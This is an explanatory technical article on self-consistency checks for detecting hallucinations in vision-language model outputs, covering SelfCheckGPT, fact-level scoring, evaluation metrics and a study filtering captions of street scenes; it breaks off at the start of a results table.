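# Self-consistency checks for detecting hallucinations in vision-language model outputs

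## Invented objects, missed objects and what agreement can measure

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Asked to describe a photograph of a street, a VLM may name the cars, the traffic lights and the weather. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and draft reports on medical scans, and researchers are testing them in driver-assistance systems. The text reads fluently whether or not it is correct, and it sometimes mentions things that are not in the image.

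A self-consistency check looks for such inventions without access to the right answer. The model describes the same image several times, with some randomness in each run, and a program compares the descriptions. A statement is more likely to be true if the other descriptions support it. If none do, it may be an invention, and the system can delete it. The method needs no labelled data or access to the model's inner workings. However, it requires several runs per image and deletes some true statements along with the false ones.

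### From an image to a sentence

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual VLM as having three parts: a vision encoder, a mapping network and a language model. Vo (2026) traces the data through them in *From Pixels to Prompts*. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then updates each vector using the others, so the vector for a square showing black rubber can also encode that the rubber belongs to a wheel. The mapping network converts the updated vectors into the format the language model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments it builds text from. The language model receives these visual tokens, followed by the tokens of the user's request.

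From there, the model works like any other text generator. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling procedure picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the next step begins. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) gives a plain account of sampling.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the pick. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the rule. If the model assigns token $x$ the probability $p(x)$, then at temperature $t$ the sampler draws from

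$$p_t(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/t}}.$$

At temperature $t = 1$, the probabilities stay as they are. Higher values flatten them, and as $t$ approaches 0, the chance of choosing the most probable token approaches 100%. In an invented example, the model gives "car" 60%, "van" 30% and "truck" 10% after "There is a parked". These become 78%, 20% and 2% at $t = 0.5$, and 47%, 33% and 19% at $t = 2$. The model uses each chosen token as input for all later steps, so one different choice can change the rest of the description.

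Some variation remains even at temperature 0. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. They differed because a server groups requests differently depending on its load, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. This produces tiny rounding differences that occasionally change which token is chosen. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. A consistency check therefore has to compare the meaning of descriptions rather than their wording.

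Raising the temperature to expose more disagreement may not improve detection. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports a test on text answers at five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures produced more varied meanings but did not consistently improve the separation of hallucinated from correct answers. Some of the added variety was unrelated to errors, and the best temperature depended on the dataset.

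### Why the text can name something that is not there

Training teaches the language model to predict the next token of a reference text. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* points out that this objective has no term for preserving the image content in the visual tokens. If "sink" usually follows "toilet" in the training captions, a model can score well by writing "sink" whenever the picture shows a bathroom.

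Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe this case in *Two Causes, Not One*. A model shown a picture of a toilet correctly confirms the toilet but also confirms a sink that is not there. They attribute the error to co-occurrence in the training data, where toilets and sinks appear together so often that some visual features of one come to count as evidence for the other.

Measurements inside the models point the same way. *FADE* (2026) separated the contribution of a model's attention layers, which gather information from the image, from that of its feed-forward layers, which it identifies as the source of learned language habits. Attention pushed towards the right answer both in 40 correct predictions and in 10 wrong ones. The feed-forward contribution in layers 16 to 22 pushed towards the right answer in the correct cases (+8.4) but away from it in the wrong ones (−3.5). Ten wrong cases is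 a small sample, but the result fits a finding in *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), which examined the common belief that models invent objects when they attend too little to the image. In captions of 5,000 photographs, invented objects did get less image attention on average, but they also tended to come later in the caption, where every word gets less. At the same position in the text, invented objects mostly received as much image attention as real ones, or more.

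One invented object can lead to further errors in the same description. In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues give the example of a caption that mentions nonexistent apples and then says where they are. The second error follows from the first because the model continues its own text. A new run starts without that text, which is a reason to compare separate descriptions rather than sentences within one description.

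Whether the apples reappear depends on why they appeared in the first place. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) collected captions from many VLMs and had people mark the false sentences. They also measured how probable each sentence was under a language model (Llama 4) when it was paired with a random image. The false sentences were more probable than the true ones. A model would tend to write a false sentence like these regardless of the image, so it may well turn up in several descriptions, which should worry anyone relying on agreement.

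VLMs often answer questions about a picture even when the input image is blank or unrelated, an extreme case that researchers call mirage. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% across 14 VLMs. *MIRAGE* (2026) found no noticeable difference between descriptions of absent images and descriptions of real ones. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), additional training cut the mirage rate from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models then sometimes refused to answer questions about valid images.

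### Hallucination and omission

In a check on image descriptions, a hallucination is a statement in the output that the input image does not support. This definition is narrower than the usual one for text-only models because the image is the evidence. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination in text-only models as fluent content that is factually wrong or lacks support from external evidence. Wada and colleagues distinguish errors about objects, attributes (such as colour), numbers, written text, relations (such as left and right) and named entities. In captions by GPT-4o, wrong attributes made up 35% of the errors and wrong objects 30%.

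Several groups also count omissions as hallucinations, meaning cases where the output fails to mention something relevant in the image. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, list three kinds of hallucination for driving: naming objects that are not there, failing to identify objects that are, and refusing to process the image. This broad usage is practical, since a car's perception system has to avoid all three, but it obscures a difference that determines what a consistency check can do. A program can score and delete text that describes an invented object, but an omission leaves no text to score or delete.

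Invented and missed objects also differ in their consequences and causes. A car that detects a nonexistent pedestrian brakes unnecessarily, but one that misses a real pedestrian may kill them. Si and colleagues give an example of a missed object in a picture of a person holding a spoon. The model's attention covered the right spot, but it answered no when asked whether there was a spoon. They conclude that many omissions arise when the model has registered an object but assigns too little confidence to it. They also tested visual contrastive decoding, an established technique against hallucination that compares the model's output on the real image with its output on a distorted one, and found that it reduced omissions but added inventions.

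Captions often omit details even before any filtering. The benchmark *CapProbe* (2026) asks a judge model many detailed questions about an image, giving it only the caption. With captions from the best model tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge could answer 73.68% of the questions, and the captions lacked the information needed for roughly a quarter.

### The check, step by step

Most of the published checks are variants of one procedure, which goes back to SelfCheckGPT, a method for text without images.

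1. The captioner, the model that describes the image, writes a description. This is the main response, the text whose statements are under examination.
2. A program splits the main response into statements, usually sentences.
3. The captioner describes the same input several more times, with randomness. These texts are the comparison samples.
4. The checker, which may be the same model as the captioner, reads one statement next to one comparison sample and outputs whether the sample supports the statement.
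5. The program computes a support score for each statement: the share (or number) of comparison samples that support it.
6. The program deletes from the main response every statement whose support score is under a threshold. This step is exclusion.

In step 2, a sentence can be partly right. Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *BetterCheck* with MiniCPM-V, an open model. The prompt asked for one object per sentence, in the form "There are cars", but MiniCPM-V did not follow it consistently and put several objects in one sentence. A visible vehicle could then share its sentence with a fire hydrant that was not in the picture, and deleting the sentence to remove the hydrant would also remove the vehicle.

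In step 4 of this basic version, the checker compares only text and does not receive the image. A statement also loses support when a comparison sample doesn't mention what it describes. If the main response mentions a cyclist in the distance and the comparison samples all leave the cyclist out, the statement's support score is zero even though none of them contradicts it.

So the support score measures how reliably the model repeats a statement. The model may repeat it because it is true or because the model habitually generates it. Alansari and Luqman judge that consistency methods in general struggle with subtle factual errors and depend heavily on how the model is prompted and sampled.

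### Counting what the filter keeps and what it loses

After exclusion, every statement of the main response falls into one of four cells.

| | Kept | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **True statement** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **False statement** | $c$ | $d$ |

Precision is $a/(a+c)$, the share of the statements kept that are true. Retention is $a/(a+b)$, the share of true statements that the check keeps. The catch rate is $d/(c+d)$, the share of false statements that it flags.

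Readers of the cleaned text care about precision, but it is a poor guide to the filter's quality because it is high before any filtering. Of the roughly 104,300 sentences in the collection by Saito and colleagues, about 84% were true. The share was 93.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, so a filter that deletes nothing from GPT-5's captions has a precision of 93.5%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, has the same weakness. Zohrabi and colleagues note that calling every object in their captions correct scores over 84%.

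The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is harder to flatter:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the filter's verdicts have no correlation with the truth. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because it is high only if the filter does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix.

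In the street-scene test in *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues used GPT-4o as both captioner and checker. They report a precision of 99.72%, a retention of 91.43%, a catch rate of 40.91% and an MCC of 0.075. Human annotators had found 99.6% of the sentences correct before filtering. These rates imply that, per 1,000 sentences, the filter deleted about 85 true statements and about 2 false ones, raising precision by about a tenth of a percentage point.

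The MCC errs somewhat in the other direction. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) shows that it shifts with the mix of classes and can come out too low when one class is rare. With the same retention and catch rate on an even mix of true and false statements, the MCC would be 0.37, which is far above 0.075 but still does not indicate a strong filter. MCC values from datasets with different error rates are therefore not directly comparable.

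None of these three rates measures what the main response left out. That requires coverage, the share of the relevant image content that the final output still mentions. Measuring coverage takes an independent list of what the image contains, and researchers count covered items differently. In *CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), people write the list, and an item counts as covered if the caption mentions it, even incorrectly, so a caption that calls a red bus blue still covers the colour of the bus. *ReflectCAP* (2026) instead uses questions that a model must answer correctly from the caption alone. Among the captioners that Liu and colleagues tested, high precision did not reliably go with high coverage.

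Precision, recall and specificity depend on which class researchers call "positive", and researchers choose differently. In *BetterCheck* a true sentence is positive, so "recall" means retention and "specificity" means catch rate. In *ZINA* the hallucinated words are positive, so "recall" means catch rate. The F1 score, a widely used average of precision and recall, also changes with this choice, as *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* explains. The MCC does not, according to *ESR Essentials*, a guide for medical imaging.

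### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A main response contains 100 statements, of which 85 are true. The captioner draws four comparison samples, independently of one another. A true statement recurs in any one sample with probability 0.8, a false one with probability 0.3, and the checker makes no mistakes. The chance that a statement with recurrence probability $p$ gets support from at least $k$ of the four samples is then

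$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{j=k}^{4} \binom{4}{j} p^j (1-p)^{4-j}.$$

| Samples required | True kept (of 85) | False kept (of 15) | Precision | Retention | Catch rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 85 | 15 | 85% | 100% | 0% | undefined |
| 2 of 4 | 82.7 | 5.2 | 94% | 97% | 65% | 0.68 |
| 3 of 4 | 69.6 | 1.3 | 98% | 82% | 92% | 0.58 |
| 4 of 4 | 34.8 | 0.1 | over 99% | 41% | 99% | 0.30 |

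The looser rule keeps 97% of the true statements and 35% of the false ones. Moving to three of four removes another four false statements and another thirteen true ones. Precision rises with each row of the table, while the MCC falls. Whether the stricter rule is worth it depends on how harmful a false statement is compared with the loss of a true one, which the table doesn't measure.

The scores here also depend on which class is treated as positive. With true statements as the positive class, the looser rule has a recall of 97% and an F1 score of 96%. With false statements as the positive class, the same rule on the same data has a recall of 65% and an F1 score of 72%.

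The example's weak point is its assumption that all false statements recur equally often. A false statement that recurs with probability 0.9 passes the stricter rule 95% of the time, more often than a typical true one. Agreement cannot expose such a repeated error, because the model makes it in most or all samples. Suppose five of the fifteen false statements recur with probability 0.9 and the other ten never recur. The average is still 0.3, but the stricter rule now lets through almost five false statements instead of one. Drawing more samples only makes those five more certain to pass.

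By the same arithmetic, true statements that the model rarely makes are also likely to be deleted. If a half-hidden pedestrian appears in only 30% of the descriptions, a correct mention gets the same low support score as an invention, and the stricter rule deletes it 92% of the time. If Si and colleagues are right that omissions come from low confidence, these are the objects that the captioner was already close to leaving out.

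Suppose the image contains 120 relevant facts and each of the 85 true statements reports a different one. The main response then covers 71% of these facts before the check, 69% after the looser rule and 58% after the stricter one. It never included the other 35 facts, so deleting statements cannot add them, even if all four comparison samples mention them.

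## SelfCheckGPT: the method as first built for text

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced the check for text-only large language models (LLMs) in *SelfCheckGPT*. They wanted a method that needed only the ability to ask the model the same question again. A model's token probabilities carry some information about its errors, but ChatGPT, then new, returned only text. Looking up each claim in a database works only if the database covers the subject.

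SelfCheckGPT uses two unfinished sentences to illustrate its premise that known facts recur across samples while invented ones vary. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the name doesn't identify a particular person, so the probability is spread over many professions. The sampler still picks one, and the sentence reads as confidently as the one about Messi. If the model completes both sentences again, Messi is still a footballer, but John Smith probably has a different job.

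This premise covers errors that come from ignorance, but it fits habitual errors less well, such as when a VLM mentions a sink that isn't in a picture of a toilet. It also requires samples to differ when the model is unsure. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), samples from models trained to follow instructions may vary little in meaning even then.

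### Five ways to score a sentence

SelfCheckGPT draws $N$ comparison samples $S^1, \dots, S^N$ and uses them to score each sentence $r_i$ of the main response. A score near 0 means the samples are consistent with the sentence, and a score near 1 means the sentence is probably a hallucination. This scale runs opposite to the support score. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of computing the SelfCheckGPT score.

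The first uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are by comparing the vectors a language model computes for their words. For each sample, the program takes the highest similarity between $r_i$ and any sentence in the sample. It then averages these values over the samples and subtracts the average from 1.

The question-answering variant generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A separate system answers each question using the main response and then using each sample, and every mismatch counts against the sentence.

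The n-gram variant builds a very simple language model by counting words in the samples and the main response. Its best version scores a sentence by its rarest word, so a surname or year that occurs in just one of the texts makes the sentence suspicious. This variant needs the least computation, and its score has no upper limit.

The fourth variant uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" class). A classifier called DeBERTa-v3-large reads a sample followed by the sentence and outputs a logit for each class. SelfCheckGPT uses only $z_e$ for entailment and $z_c$ for contradiction. From these it computes a probability of contradiction $c_n$ for each sample, and the score is the average over the samples:

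$$c_n = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}, \qquad \text{NLI score of } r_i = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{N}.$$

Leaving out the neutral class matters when a sample doesn't mention the point. Suppose the classifier gives 90% to neutral, 8% to contradiction and 2% to entailment. The formula turns this into a score of 0.8, close to a firm contradiction. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to turn the same output into a support score: the probability of entailment (0.02 here), entailment as a share of entailment plus contradiction (0.20), and one minus the probability of contradiction (0.92). Descriptions of a busy scene often omit things that other descriptions mention, so this choice could determine whether a true detail is kept.

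The fifth variant, prompting, gives an LLM one sample as context and one sentence, and asks "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" The program converts the answer into a number $x_i^n$, with Yes as 0, No as 1 and anything else (N/A) as 0.5, and takes the average:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{Prompt}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n.$$

If 20 samples give 14 Yes, 5 No and 1 N/A, the score is (5 + 0.5)/20 = 0.275. GPT-3 answered Yes or No 98% of the time. The correct answer is No for both contradictions and omissions.

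### The test on GPT-3's biographies

Manakul and colleagues needed texts with real errors. They chose 238 subjects at random from the longest fifth of WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, to avoid very obscure people. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each. They generated the main response at temperature 0 and the 20 comparison samples at temperature 1.

Human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences of the main responses. They judged 39.9% to be entirely hallucinated, 33.1% to be partly false and 27.0% to be accurate. Two annotators labelled each of 201 sentences, and the worse label counted if they disagreed.

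The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which summarises performance over all thresholds. When false sentences are the positive class, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that are flagged. A random ordering scores about 73.0, the percentage of sentences that are false.

| Method | False sentences | Entirely false sentences, harder subset | True sentences | Correlation over passages |
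|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's probability for the least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| Single-word counts | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

The first three columns of numbers are AUC-PR, and the last is the Pearson correlation, times 100, between a passage's average score and the human judgement of it. On false sentences, only NLI and prompting beat GPT-3's own token probabilities. Manakul and colleagues consider NLI the most practical choice because it performs almost as well as prompting with much less computation.

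The harder subset leaves out 32 passages that GPT-3 made up entirely, on which nearly any method would do well. In the remaining passages, only entirely false sentences count as positives. Prompting scores 53.2 against a baseline of 29.7, a real gain that still leaves many mistakes. Some of these mistakes are reasonable, because partly false sentences count as negatives and the check loses points for flagging them.

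Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. With 4 samples instead of 20, the passage correlation for prompting fell only from 78.3 to 76.5. ChatGPT did the checking both times, so the best results don't strictly come from a model checking itself. When GPT-3 checked its own text with 4 samples, the correlation was 73.1. According to the counts in the appendix of *SelfCheckGPT*, the two checkers gave the same answer for 82% of the 7,632 sentence-sample pairs.

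Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. For prompting, this barely changed the AUC-PR on all false sentences, from 93.4 to 93.6. On the harder subset, the AUC-PR rose from 53.2 to 65.3, and the passage correlation rose from 78.3 to 85.9. Repeated samples were therefore a good substitute for evidence in finding the many false sentences in this dataset, but a weaker one in making finer distinctions.

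### What changes when most statements are true

In image captions, by contrast, most sentences are true, as the collection by Saito and colleagues showed. We can illustrate the effect by applying an imaginary filter to 1,000 sentences. The filter always flags 80% of the false sentences and 20% of the true ones.

| Share of sentences that are false | False sentences flagged | True sentences flagged | Share of flags that are right |
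|---|---|---|---|
| 73% (GPT-3's biographies) | 584 | 54 | 92% |
| 16% (the caption collection) | 128 | 168 | 43% |
| 6.5% (GPT-5's captions) | 52 | 187 | 22% |

The filter is equally good in every row. Nearly all its deletions from the biographies are correct, but in GPT-5's captions it deletes more than three true sentences for each false one. So an AUC-PR of 93 on the biographies is little help in predicting how often a deletion from a caption would be correct.

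A second text dataset with fewer errors shows the same pattern. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) ran SelfCheckGPT with Llama-3.1-70B as the checker. Prompting scored 93.6 on the biographies but only 46.9 on 460 answers to varied questions, in which 21.7% of the sentences were false. NLI scored 32.6 on those answers. The random baseline also fell, from 73.0 to 21.7, so prompting was still well above chance. The questions and the models that answered them also differed, so the lower error rate may not explain the whole drop.

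Hallucination rates can vary a lot even within one benchmark. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found a 37-fold difference between subject areas. Many later studies therefore report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false item gets a worse score than a randomly chosen true one. It doesn't depend on the mix of true and false items, and chance performance is 50%. However, it doesn't measure how many true statements a particular threshold will delete.

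### Checking facts instead of sentences

A third of the sentences in the biographies were partly false, and deleting such a sentence also removes whatever is true in it. To avoid this, Sawczyn and colleagues break sentences into facts. Each fact is a triple of head, relation and tail, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). An LLM lists the people and things in the main response, then the relations between them, then the triples that each sentence contains. It found about three triples per sentence in the biographies.

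FactSelfCheck has several ways to score a triple. One of them extracts triples from the comparison samples as well and counts how many samples contain the same one:

$$\mathcal{H}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of samples that contain } f}{N}.$$

Another method uses an LLM to check whether the full text of each sample supports the triple, as SelfCheckGPT does for sentences. Giving a sentence the score of its worst-scoring fact worked better than averaging the scores of all its facts.

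The passage about the Bosnian goalkeeper Kenan Hasagić shows the difference between scoring sentences and scoring facts. GPT-3 wrote in its first sentence that he was born in April 1988 and is a Bosnian professional footballer who plays as a midfielder for Željezničar. He was actually born in February 1980. SelfCheckGPT gave that sentence the worst possible score, 1.0, and the other three sentences 0.9 or 1.0, so excluding high-scoring sentences would delete the whole passage. When the facts in the first sentence were scored separately, the date of birth got 1.00 and the position 0.55, but the nationality got 0.00 and the profession 0.20. A threshold of 0.3 would remove the two errors and keep the two true facts.

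GPT-4o labelled 5,488 facts across the whole dataset by comparing them with the Wikipedia biographies. Sawczyn and colleagues compared FactSelfCheck with SelfCheckGPT, giving each fact the average SelfCheckGPT score of the sentences it appeared in.

| Method | True facts kept (of 1,783) | False facts flagged (of 3,705) | Retention | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 570 | 3,503 | 32% | 95% |
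| FactSelfCheck, facts against sample texts | 951 | 3,530 | 53% | 95% |

These counts correspond to Matthews correlation coefficients of 0.36 and 0.56. The finer unit saved 381 true facts at nearly the same catch rate, but it still discarded 47% of the true facts, which would be a heavy loss for a system that must not overlook anything. The corresponding AUC-PR of 93.4 does not reflect this loss, because two thirds of the facts were false.

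Flagging individual facts instead of whole sentences also helps a model correct its text. When Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the biographies without any hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. Giving it a list of the suspicious sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of the suspicious facts raised it to 31%. Most of the text was still false, since GPT-4o had to make the corrections from memory.

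Bouchard and colleagues compared units more broadly, across several LLMs and datasets, and found that scoring single claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. The claims can be short plain statements and don't need to be triples. Averaging how strongly each sample entails a claim worked as well as or better than more complicated schemes. Removing low-scoring claims was highly effective at making long answers more factual.

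### What the check costs

With $N$ samples and $k$ sentences, the prompting variant needs one call for the main response, $N$ calls for the samples and $k \times N$ calls to the checker. A typical biography had 8 sentences, so one passage requires 1 + 20 + 160 = 181 calls with 20 samples, or 37 with 4 samples. *SelfCheckGPT* puts the cost of the checking calls for the whole dataset at about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT, at 2023 prices.

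Checking facts can cost more or less than this, depending on the variant. Sawczyn and colleagues give formulas for the number of calls after the texts exist. For a passage with 8 sentences, 23 facts (the average in their data) and 20 samples, these come to:

| Method | Calls after generation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | sentences × samples | 160 |
| FactSelfCheck, facts against sample texts | 2 + sentences + facts × samples | 470 |
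| FactSelfCheck, counting identical triples | 2 + sentences + samples | 30 |

Counting triples takes little compute because the LLM processes each sample only once. It was the weakest FactSelfCheck variant on the biographies, but it did best on the dataset with fewer errors.

A smaller checker would need less computation per call, but the task can be too hard for it. Manakul and colleagues reported that weaker models such as LLaMA could not do it. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) tested newer small models on the same biographies with 4 samples. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) reached an AUROC of 67.0%, while Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) were at chance, with 49.3% and 51.7%. The paper proposes also sampling possible next sentences, since false sentences tend to lead to more false ones. Replacing some of the full samples with these sentences can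 reduce the number of generated tokens without hurting detection. On the biographies, the sampled sentences raised Gemma 3 to 58.3%, but Llama 3.1 gained only 0.3 points and Qwen 2.5 did not improve.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, reduce the computation needed to generate the samples. Answers to the same question often start with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is", and the LLM computes the same next-token logits each time. Their pipeline stores the tokens and logits of each finished answer. As long as a new answer matches the beginning of a stored one, the pipeline samples from the stored logits instead of running the model. Once the new answer differs from all the stored ones, the LLM generates the rest as usual.

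This step alone doesn't change the distribution of the samples, and in one test it avoided 57% of the model runs. Two further steps raised the figure to 67% by making the samples less random. The program takes a stored token without sampling if the model gives it a probability above 80%, and it lowers the temperature for words that add little to the answer.

In eight combinations of model and dataset, generation became 1.9 to 2.8 times faster. The average AUROC across the detection methods tested fell by at most 0.5 points. Individual methods changed more, with SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore improving by up to 3.3 points in five of the eight cases but losing 5.0 points in one.

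The savings would probably be smaller for image descriptions. Gao and colleagues asked for brief, one-sentence answers. Reuse ends at the first token that differs, and two descriptions of a street may differ after a few words. The pipeline also doesn't reduce the $k \times N$ checking calls, which make up most of the calls in the prompting variant.

### How it compares with later text detectors

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 text datasets, using the same answers and the same five samples for every detector. It included SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore and with NLI, but not with prompting, and judged whole answers instead of sentences. On Llama-3.2-3B, SelfCheckGPT had an average AUROC of 69.3% with BERTScore and 67.9% with NLI, compared with 58.0% for asking the model how confident it was. The best method, MIND, reached 75.5%, but it reads the model's internal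 states, which users of a commercial model usually cannot access.

The gap was wider on some newer models. In question answering with Qwen3-8B, both SelfCheckGPT variants scored about 62%. Self-evaluation, which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "False", scored 76.9% without any samples. Cherif also found that self-evaluation beat a self-consistency check, 68.8% to 63.8%, on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra computation for repeated generation is worthwhile only in some tasks.

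However, rankings from a single study are not very reliable. On trivia questions with Llama 2, Gao and colleagues measured 86.4% for semantic entropy, a related method that groups answers by meaning, and 64.9% for SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore. But in the question-answering tests by Li and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT scored higher than semantic entropy on all four models.

In two of their tasks, as in image description, the evidence is part of the input. In summarisation, SelfCheckGPT with NLI scored between 59% and 70% depending on the model, and was the best of all 16 detectors on Llama-3.2-3B. For answers based on retrieved documents, it scored between 61% and 71%.

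## Filtering captions of street scenes: the Gothenburg study of 2024

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology adapted SelfCheckGPT to images from car cameras in 2024. They already knew that VLMs can miss people on the road. *Evaluating and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in Perception Tasks* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2024), published a month earlier, tested two models by asking them whether an image contained a pedestrian. OpenAI's GPT-4V detected pedestrians in all of the American images that contained them and in 90% of the Swedish ones. LLaVA, an open model, detected them in 39% and 31%, below the roughly 50% that random answers achieved.

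The team also asked each question three times and took the majority answer. This did not effectively reduce errors in a model that misses many pedestrians, probably because voting makes it miss even more. If LLaVA has a 39% chance of detecting a pedestrian each time, independently, then at least two of three answers are right only 34% of the time. Using earlier video frames worked better. One rule counted a pedestrian as present if the model had detected one in each of the two previous frames, even if it detected none in the current frame.

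In *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) had VLMs list what was visible in a street scene rather than answer yes or no. They then deleted the sentences that other captions of the same image did not support.

### The images

The study used 920 images from the Waymo Open Dataset and 920 from PREPER CITY. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, collected its data in six American cities, including San Francisco, Phoenix and Detroit. The part of the dataset for perception research has 2,030 segments of 20 seconds each, with labels for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Waymo releases the dataset for research only and says that nobody should use it to evaluate the real-life performance of any vehicle.

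PREPER CITY comes from Gothenburg. *Towards Leveraging Underutilized IoT Resources for Automotive Software*, the first author's thesis (Mahawatta Dona, 2025), describes it as 114 drives of about 15 minutes each, with more than 1.5 million video frames. The team added it because Waymo's images show American vehicles and driving styles. They limited the number of images because of processing time and the price of GPT-4o, and chose images that fairly represented different kinds of road users.

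Neither dataset focuses on dangerous situations. A separate dataset with a similar name, PREPER, contains 160 pre-crash sequences that researchers recorded on a test track. Bakker (2022), in *PREPER dataset for safety evaluation of AI object perception*, explains that it was meant to fill a gap in public data, which covered only normal driving.

### One caption in the pipeline

GPT-4o and LLaVA each described every image five times. The prompt required short sentences of the form "There are [object]". The first caption was the main response, and the other four were comparison samples.

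The checker was either GPT-4o or Llama3, an open language model that can run inside a vehicle without a connection to a server. It answered the yes-or-no question from SelfCheckGPT for each sentence paired with each comparison sample. The program then deleted every sentence with a support score under 50%, a threshold the authors call arbitrary. With four samples, a sentence needed support from at least two to stay.

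In this invented example, an image shows parked cars, a bus and a distant cyclist, but no pedestrians. The model's first caption is "There are cars. There are buses. There are cyclists. There are pedestrians." Of the other four captions, all mention cars, three mention buses, one mentions cyclists and one mentions pedestrians.

| Sentence | True? | Support score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are cars. | Yes | 4 of 4 | Kept |
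| There are buses. | Yes | 3 of 4 | Kept |
| There are cyclists. | Yes | 1 of 4 | Deleted |
| There are pedestrians. | No | 1 of 4 | Deleted |

The filtered caption is "There are cars. There are buses." The filter removed the false sentence, but it also removed the true one about the cyclist. Changing the threshold would not help, because both sentences have the same support score.

A second check then marked the whole caption as consistent or inconsistent with the other captions. A system could withhold captions flagged as inconsistent. Suppose the check flags the example caption because the five descriptions disagree about who is on the road. The flag would be reasonable for the original caption, which contained a false sentence, but the filtered caption no longer has one.

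The example takes 21 model calls before the whole-caption check. Some of these calls can run in parallel, but the delay is still a problem in traffic. In the pedestrian experiment, GPT-4V took 8.1 seconds on average to answer one question about a full image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 110 metres in that time.

### Two meanings of a correct caption

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues scored the captions using two definitions of correctness. A caption is correct under the first if every road user it mentions is in the dataset's labels, and under the second if it mentions every road user in the labels. They regard the second definition as crucial for driving.

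Eight frames from PREPER CITY in which the only labelled road user is a pedestrian illustrate the difference. In one frame, the caption and the comparison caption are both "There is a tree". They agree and contain no invented road user, but both omit the pedestrian. In another frame, both captions are "There is a vehicle". They agree again, but this is a repeated error, since the vehicle is invented and the pedestrian is missing.

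The labels in this illustration name types of road user instead of individuals, and so do captions in the required format. "There are pedestrians" therefore covers everyone on the pavement, and a caption can count as complete even if the model noticed only one of six people there.

The second definition applies only to whole captions, because no single sentence could mention everything in the scene. Filtering only deletes text from captions, so it may raise the share of captions that overlook a road user but cannot lower it.

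### What the whole-caption check caught

The published scores measure the whole-caption check, first on the original captions and then on the filtered ones. Retention and catch rate therefore refer to whole captions here, not to single statements. These are the results for invented road users:

| Captioner | Checker | Captions | Precision | Retention | Catch rate | MCC |
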